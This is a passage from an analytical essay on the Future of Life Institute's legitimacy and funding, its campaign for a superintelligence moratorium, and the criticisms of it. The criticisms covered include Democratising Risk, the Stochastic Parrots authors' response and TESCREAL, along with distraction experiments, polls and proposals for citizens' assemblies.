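The EU AI Act comes closest to a deliberate choice. Elected politicians debated it for years and included penalties, although they chose to regulate powerful models instead of stopping them. Anthropic's delay was early enough, but it bound nobody else and Anthropic could end it at any time. A company can stop its own work without anyone's permission, but it is harder to say whether it is entitled to continue, because most of the people who would bear the risk are not its customers or shareholders.

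Congress would have to enact the kind of legal waiting period Amodei wants, and some members already want to go further. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, who called in November for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. She was responding to a warning from Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, that people could lose control of such systems. Wang also asked his industry to reconsider the assumption that superintelligence was inevitable.

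## Who decides, and who pays for the institutes

FLI wants humanity as a whole to decide whether anyone may build superintelligence, but the five directors who oversee its positions were not elected by the public and cannot be voted out. The same is true of most campaigning charities, and a private group needs nobody's permission to make a proposal. It needs a stronger justification to say what the public wants or to define a danger on everyone's behalf. Critics have questioned the institutes' funding and the small circle of people whose ideas they spread.

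### Where the money came from

Elon Musk's $10 million paid for FLI's first grants, but in 2020 FLI's revenue was only about $482,000, according to InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*, a profile by a conservative research group. The following year Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave FLI a very large number of Shiba Inu coins, a cryptocurrency that began as a joke about dogs. The coins' anonymous creator had sent him half of the total supply.

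Buterin's gift is usually valued at $665.8 million, but nobody could have sold that many coins at the quoted price. When he gave a tenth of all Shiba Inu coins to a Covid relief fund in India that May, the price fell by 33 per cent, Fortune (2021) reported. FLI's total revenue for 2021 was $549.5 million, about $116 million less than the stated value of this one gift. American charities subtract losses on asset sales from the revenue they report in tax filings, so FLI probably realised a little under $550 million. That is more than 50 times Musk's $10 million, although news reports continued to describe FLI as Musk-backed.

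Most of the money soon left FLI's own books. Its assets were $537.1 million at the end of 2021, but FLI's *Statements of Financial Position* list $11.8 million a year later and $1.8 million at the end of 2023. A related charity, the Lightcone Foundation, probably holds at least part of what remains. FLI's audited *Financial Statements* for 2025 show that Lightcone supplied $45.2 million of that year's $45.4 million in revenue and that FLI's executive director sits on Lightcone's board. The accounts do not state where Lightcone got the money, but FLI's *Finances* page explains that part of Buterin's gift serves as an endowment, and that money from it covered the gap between FLI's income and spending in 2025.

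FLI spent $17.4 million in 2024, according to tax filings published by ProPublica, and $46.2 million in 2025. The 2025 total included $26.7 million in grants to other charities, $5.8 million for marketing and communications, and $5 million for payroll.

FLI refuses money from governments and AI companies, and it says that Buterin has no formal or informal role in its decisions. His own writing supports this, since in a 2023 essay he favoured speeding up defensive technologies, which is closer to Bostrom's differential technological development than to FLI's moratorium. FLI's endowment also lets it take positions that anger almost anyone without going bankrupt, but this independence removes a check. No outsider could now close FLI by withholding its budget, as Congress could with the Office of Technology Assessment.

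### A few donors and many institutes

Jaan Tallinn has founded or funded much of the field. He co-founded both CSER and FLI, gave money to MIRI, and supports many smaller groups through a grant programme. He was also an early investor in DeepMind, and in 2021 he led Anthropic's first large funding round. FLI says its conflict-of-interest rules apply to him as they do to the other four directors. Still, he has had a financial interest in Anthropic, which FLI grades and which has always had the top grade in its index. Outside experts set the grades, and there is no sign that the investment influenced them. Tallinn told Semafor in 2023 that he had mixed feelings about Anthropic, because a safety-minded company is also one more company building the technology.

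Other institutes also depend on a few donors. Open Philanthropy, which paid for most of FHI's growth and for the start of Russell's centre at Berkeley, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. In 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX ran a fund for long-term causes that had committed roughly $160 million by September. FTX went bankrupt in November, and the fund's staff resigned and warned that the fund probably couldn't honour many of its grants.

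Dependence on a few rich people affects which arguments have an office and a press team behind them, and sometimes who reports on those arguments, though it does not make an argument wrong. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* includes a disclosure that FLI gives money to Transformer's publisher.

### A grant offer in Sweden

In January 2023 the Swedish magazine Expo, which investigates the far right, reported that FLI had offered $100,000 to a foundation set up by Nya Dagbladet, a far-right online newspaper. Expo called the newspaper pro-Nazi. Reporters also noted that Tegmark's brother, a journalist, had written for it.

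Tegmark replied that FLI had learned of the newspaper's positions only through its background checks, a few months after making the offer, and had immediately withdrawn it. FLI said it had paid nothing, and it denied that family ties had played any part.

If this account is right, FLI's checks worked, but it should have done them before offering Nya Dagbladet anything. A few minutes of reading should have been enough to raise doubts about the newspaper. The affair suggests that FLI, a small organisation, had suddenly acquired more money than its procedures could handle. It is weak evidence about FLI's politics, since its other grants went mostly to universities and safety researchers.

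### Money for persuasion

FLI now also tries to influence voters. In February 2026 it launched Protect What's Human, a campaign that could cost up to $8 million and began in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. Cardinal & Pine's *NC ad campaign calls for AI regulations to ‘protect what’s human’* put the North Carolina share at $1.2 million, for television, streaming and online advertisements.

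Companies and investors who want lighter rules have far more to spend. Leading the Future, a political committee whose backers include OpenAI's Greg Brockman, had raised $50 million and planned to spend up to $125 million on the 2026 elections, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Meta announced another $65 million for its own committees. Public First, a committee supporting candidates who favour stricter oversight, hoped to raise $50 million, of which Anthropic pledged $20 million.

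FLI's advertising campaign focuses on jobs, children and human dignity, and doesn't mention extinction. Hardin (2026), in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*, quotes one advertisement about the hands that built America and how a machine can't "teach a son right from wrong". The choice of themes is consistent with tactical advice from Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who argue that messages about extinction have failed to mobilise people for long, and that concern rises when campaigners talk about work, relationships and mental health. They work for campaign groups, and their paper had not yet been peer reviewed.

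FLI does care about these subjects and discloses its aims on its website. But a parent in Iowa who supports rules for chatbots because of such an advertisement has not endorsed a ban on superintelligence. FLI would be claiming too much if it counted her as part of a mandate for one.

### Who defines the risk

Carla Zoe Cremer of FHI and Luke Kemp of CSER, two of the institutes' own researchers, wrote the most thorough criticism of the institutes' standing in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They argued that a small and unrepresentative group had defined existential risk for everyone. A disaster is usually defined as existential if it destroys humanity's long-term potential, so applying the definition requires some idea of what that potential is. Cremer and Kemp thought the field had mostly taken its idea from transhumanism, longtermism, and a form of utilitarianism that adds up welfare across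 all possible people, a combination they called the techno-utopian approach. Someone who does not want humanity to fill the galaxy with digital minds may not consider a future without them a catastrophe.

Cremer and Kemp also worried that such beliefs might be used to defend coercion, since almost any coercion today can seem justified if trillions of future lives are at stake. In 2019 Bostrom had discussed whether near-total surveillance of everyone might be necessary if some future technology made mass destruction easy. Cremer and Kemp wanted scholars to separate the study of extinction from beliefs about the ideal future, and they wanted ordinary citizens to help decide which risks are acceptable. They said colleagues had warned them that publishing the paper could cost them funding. If true, this supports their point about a field with few donors.

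Cremer and Kemp's argument is strong against the broad definition of existential risk but weaker against concern about extinction. A 1 per cent chance of killing everyone alive means an expected 80 million deaths, without counting future people or assuming anything about utopia. A Catholic or a socialist can object to that as easily as a transhumanist. An unrepresentative group can also be right. Climate scientists are not a random sample of humanity, and people judge their warnings by the evidence. But people cannot determine from evidence how much risk is worth taking for how much benefit, and Cremer and Kemp are right that expertise gives the institutes no special authority on that question.

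### Present harms

FLI's pause letter of March 2023 cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had helped write the paper, responded within days. They objected that the letter treated hypothetical powerful minds as the danger, while the actual harms came from companies using existing systems. Their examples included the exploitation of workers, the taking of people's data, floods of synthetic text and images, and the concentration of power in a few hands. Mitchell said, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

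They wanted companies to disclose their training data and label synthetic media, and developers to be legally responsible for what their products do. FLI's letter had also asked for labels on synthetic media, legal liability and new regulators, and FLI can fairly cite this overlap in its defence. The two groups disagreed more about their reasons, which matter when legislators have time for only one bill.

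AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit in Berlin and Zurich that investigates automated decisions, raised a related objection in 2025. It argued that narratives about long-term risk draw attention away from accountability for systems already in use, and flatter companies by portraying their products as almost limitlessly powerful. A company that says it may be building something that powerful can attract investors as well as regulators.

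FLI answers that it opposes concentrated power too. In its 2024 position, it warned against both government surveillance and corporate near-monopolies, and it offered up to $5 million for projects on the dangers of concentrated power. The companies' spending also suggests they don't find FLI's message very useful. Brockman would have little reason to fund a campaign for lighter regulation if fear of AI mainly helped OpenAI. Anthropic's $20 million fits the critics' account better, because an established company may benefit from rules that newcomers cannot afford to follow.

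FLI says it opposes concentrated power, but enforcing a moratorium would require somebody to monitor data centres across the world and stop people who broke the rules. An agency able to do this would itself hold a great deal of power, and FLI has described the need for such an agency in more detail than how to keep it in check.

### Ideological roots

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres went further in *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres traced the bundle to the twentieth-century eugenics movement, which also hoped to perfect the human species. They argued that both the wish to build AGI and the institutes that warn about AGI came from this tradition.

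Yudkowsky and Bostrom were both Extropians, and MIRI set out to build a superintelligence. Musk paid for FLI's first grants in the same year that he helped found OpenAI. By talking constantly about an all-powerful machine, these people may well have encouraged others to build one. Collingridge saw a similar "hedging circle" among electricity planners.

However, a belief's origins do not show whether it is false. The label also covers people who want opposite things, such as those at Mechanize and MIRI. Bengio and Hinton came to their worries from ordinary careers in computer science, and many of the religious groups that now support FLI reject transhumanism outright. Gebru and Torres recommend that engineers build limited systems with a defined purpose, because nobody can test a machine that is supposed to do everything. This is close to Aguirre's case for tools, so the two sides seem to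 agree at least partly about what to build.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

The claim that existential risk distracts from present harms is partly psychological, and researchers can test it. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They randomly assigned people to read news headlines that presented AI as a potential catastrophe, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits, then asked them how worried they were about different risks.

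People who had read the catastrophic headlines became more concerned about catastrophe, but they worried no less than the others about bias, misinformation and lost jobs, which counts against the distraction claim. In every group, people were much more worried about these immediate harms than about catastrophe. Hoes concluded in a University of Zurich press release that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of present ones.

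The lack of an effect is informative because a large shift in concern would have been hard to miss in a sample this big. If participants were split evenly across the three experiments and three kinds of headline, each group had about 1,200 people. Comparing two groups of that size would usually detect a difference of about a ninth of a standard deviation, which is small by the norms of survey research.

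The experiments are good evidence against Nordmann's fear that people have a fixed amount of concern, at least for readers of headlines. But the participants gave up nothing by worrying about two things at once, whereas a foundation with a fixed budget or a parliamentary committee with limited time has to choose. The experiments cannot show how much money or legislative time would have gone to present harms if nobody had talked about extinction. That would require studying budgets and agendas.

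### What people tell pollsters

FLI often cites public opinion to support its position. For its largest poll, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults online. Most respondents had only a basic or working knowledge of AI, so the pollsters first gave them a description. It used "superhuman AI" to mean roughly what FLI calls superintelligence. It also said that many researchers thought such systems might follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, and that supporters expected enormous benefits while critics warned of extreme risks.

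Thirty per cent then said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and another 34 per cent would allow it only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe. FLI adds the two to get 64 per cent. FLI reported in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) that only 5 per cent wanted it as quickly as possible. In the announcement by Hardin, Tegmark used this to claim that 95 per cent of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. That overstates the result, because the 95 per cent include about 11 per cent who would leave development to normal business processes, and others with no clear view.

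Later polls used different questions.

| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLI, February 2026 | 1,004 likely US voters | Prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be safe and controllable, and strong public support? | 69% agree, 9% disagree |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely US voters | Ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, or no regulation? | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
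| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The same voters | The same ban, or mandatory safety standards? | 21% ban, 66% standards |
| Annenberg, June–July 2026 | 1,320 US adults | Has government done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI? | 68% too little, 8% too much |

The first row comes from the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), and its wording nearly matches FLI's own statement on superintelligence. People tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement when they are offered no alternative. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a ban on everything more powerful than existing systems won by 46 points against no regulation but lost by 45 against mandatory standards. The AI Policy Institute favours regulation, so it had some reason to like that answer, and the ban it tested was broader than FLI's. No comparable poll seems to have asked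 voters to choose between a ban on superintelligence alone and strict standards, which is the choice on which FLI most needs evidence.

The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), which has no campaign on AI, also found that most people want more regulation, though its question was not about superintelligence. Results of earlier polls varied just as much with the wording. In a collection of 2023 surveys by AI Impacts, 33 per cent of people wanted to slow AI down when they could also choose to speed it up or keep the same pace. When another pollster asked whether unchecked development or regulation that slows AI was the bigger risk, 75 per cent chose unchecked development.

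The polls conflict on extinction as well. In FLI's 2025 poll, 66 per cent called it a good reason not to build superhuman AI, as high a share as for any other risk. But according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the Seismic Foundation, where two of the researchers behind the paper on campaign messages work, found that the public ranks extinction last among worries about AI, after jobs and relationships. Both findings can be true, because people can call every danger serious when they rate each one separately but have to put something last when they rank them.

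Together, the polls are good evidence that most Americans distrust a fast and lightly regulated race. That distrust has been fairly stable, as 63 per cent of Americans surveyed in September 2023 already wanted regulation to prevent superintelligence (Evanson, *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI*). The polls are much weaker evidence that most Americans would choose a ban over strict rules, and no evidence about the other 96 per cent of the world's population.

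### From a majority to consent

To agree to an operation, a patient has to know what the surgeon proposes and what the alternatives are, and the surgeon has to stop if she refuses. Ticking a box in a survey about surgery is not agreement, and a poll on superintelligence largely fails the same conditions. People answer within seconds, mostly without hearing what they would lose under a ban, and nothing happens as a result.

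Polls that inform respondents first solve part of the problem. Researchers at the University of Maryland have people weigh the arguments for and against a proposal before they answer. Of those who did, 74 per cent favoured a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. Support for two policies on deepfakes changed by only a few points after 2024, which suggests that these views were more than passing impressions. But respondents still work alone, and cannot question an expert or change the proposal.

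A citizens' assembly allows both. In early 2024 Belgium, which then held the presidency of the Council of the European Union, drew 60 residents by lot to discuss AI. Over three weekends between February and April, they heard from experts, debated, and wrote recommendations for Europe's approach to AI. Sixty people with time and information can give a more considered answer than 2,000 people with a questionnaire. But negotiators had settled the text of the EU AI Act in December, and the European Parliament approved it in March while the panel was still meeting, so the panel could advise on what came next but could not change the law. The citizens of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had more influence in 1976, because the city council had halted the riskier DNA research until they reported.

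FLI's condition of global consent would require something similar for the whole world, and FLI has supported groups that work on such methods. One of them, the Collective Intelligence Project, worked with Anthropic in 2023 to have about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The participants could vote on how the chatbot should behave, but not on whether to have it.

A global version would first need a way of choosing members. In 2021 the organisers of a Global Assembly on climate change picked 100 people by a lottery based on where the world's population lives. By that method, India would get about 18 of 100 seats, China 17 and the United States four. Most of the leading AI companies are American, and it is hard to imagine Congress accepting the decision of an assembly in which Americans had four votes. The members would need interpreters, internet access, pay for lost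 work, and briefings that neither FLI nor the companies had written. A larger assembly would be better, because if 100 randomly chosen people split 60 to 40, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so the result barely shows which side most people would take after the same discussion.

Someone would then have to decide what counts as consent. A simple majority of the world's people could overrule whole continents, while requiring every government to agree would be too strict. If each of the 193 members of the United Nations independently had a 99 per cent chance of saying yes, the chance of unanimity would be only about 14 per cent. At 95 per cent each, it would be about one in 20,000. The real odds would be better because governments influence one another, but a unanimity rule would still make the moratorium almost permanent. FLI has not proposed a threshold, although the choice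 would largely decide the outcome.

FLI also asks for global consent before lifting a moratorium but not before starting one. This looks like a double standard, and people waiting for a medical treatment that AI might discover could fairly complain that nobody asked them. The best defence is that people can end a halt they regret, with some loss, but may be unable to recover from building something they can't control. That justifies a higher threshold for building than for waiting, but it doesn't justify halting without any process. Treaties and national laws could provide one, because legislatures can debate a halt, vote on it and later repeal it.
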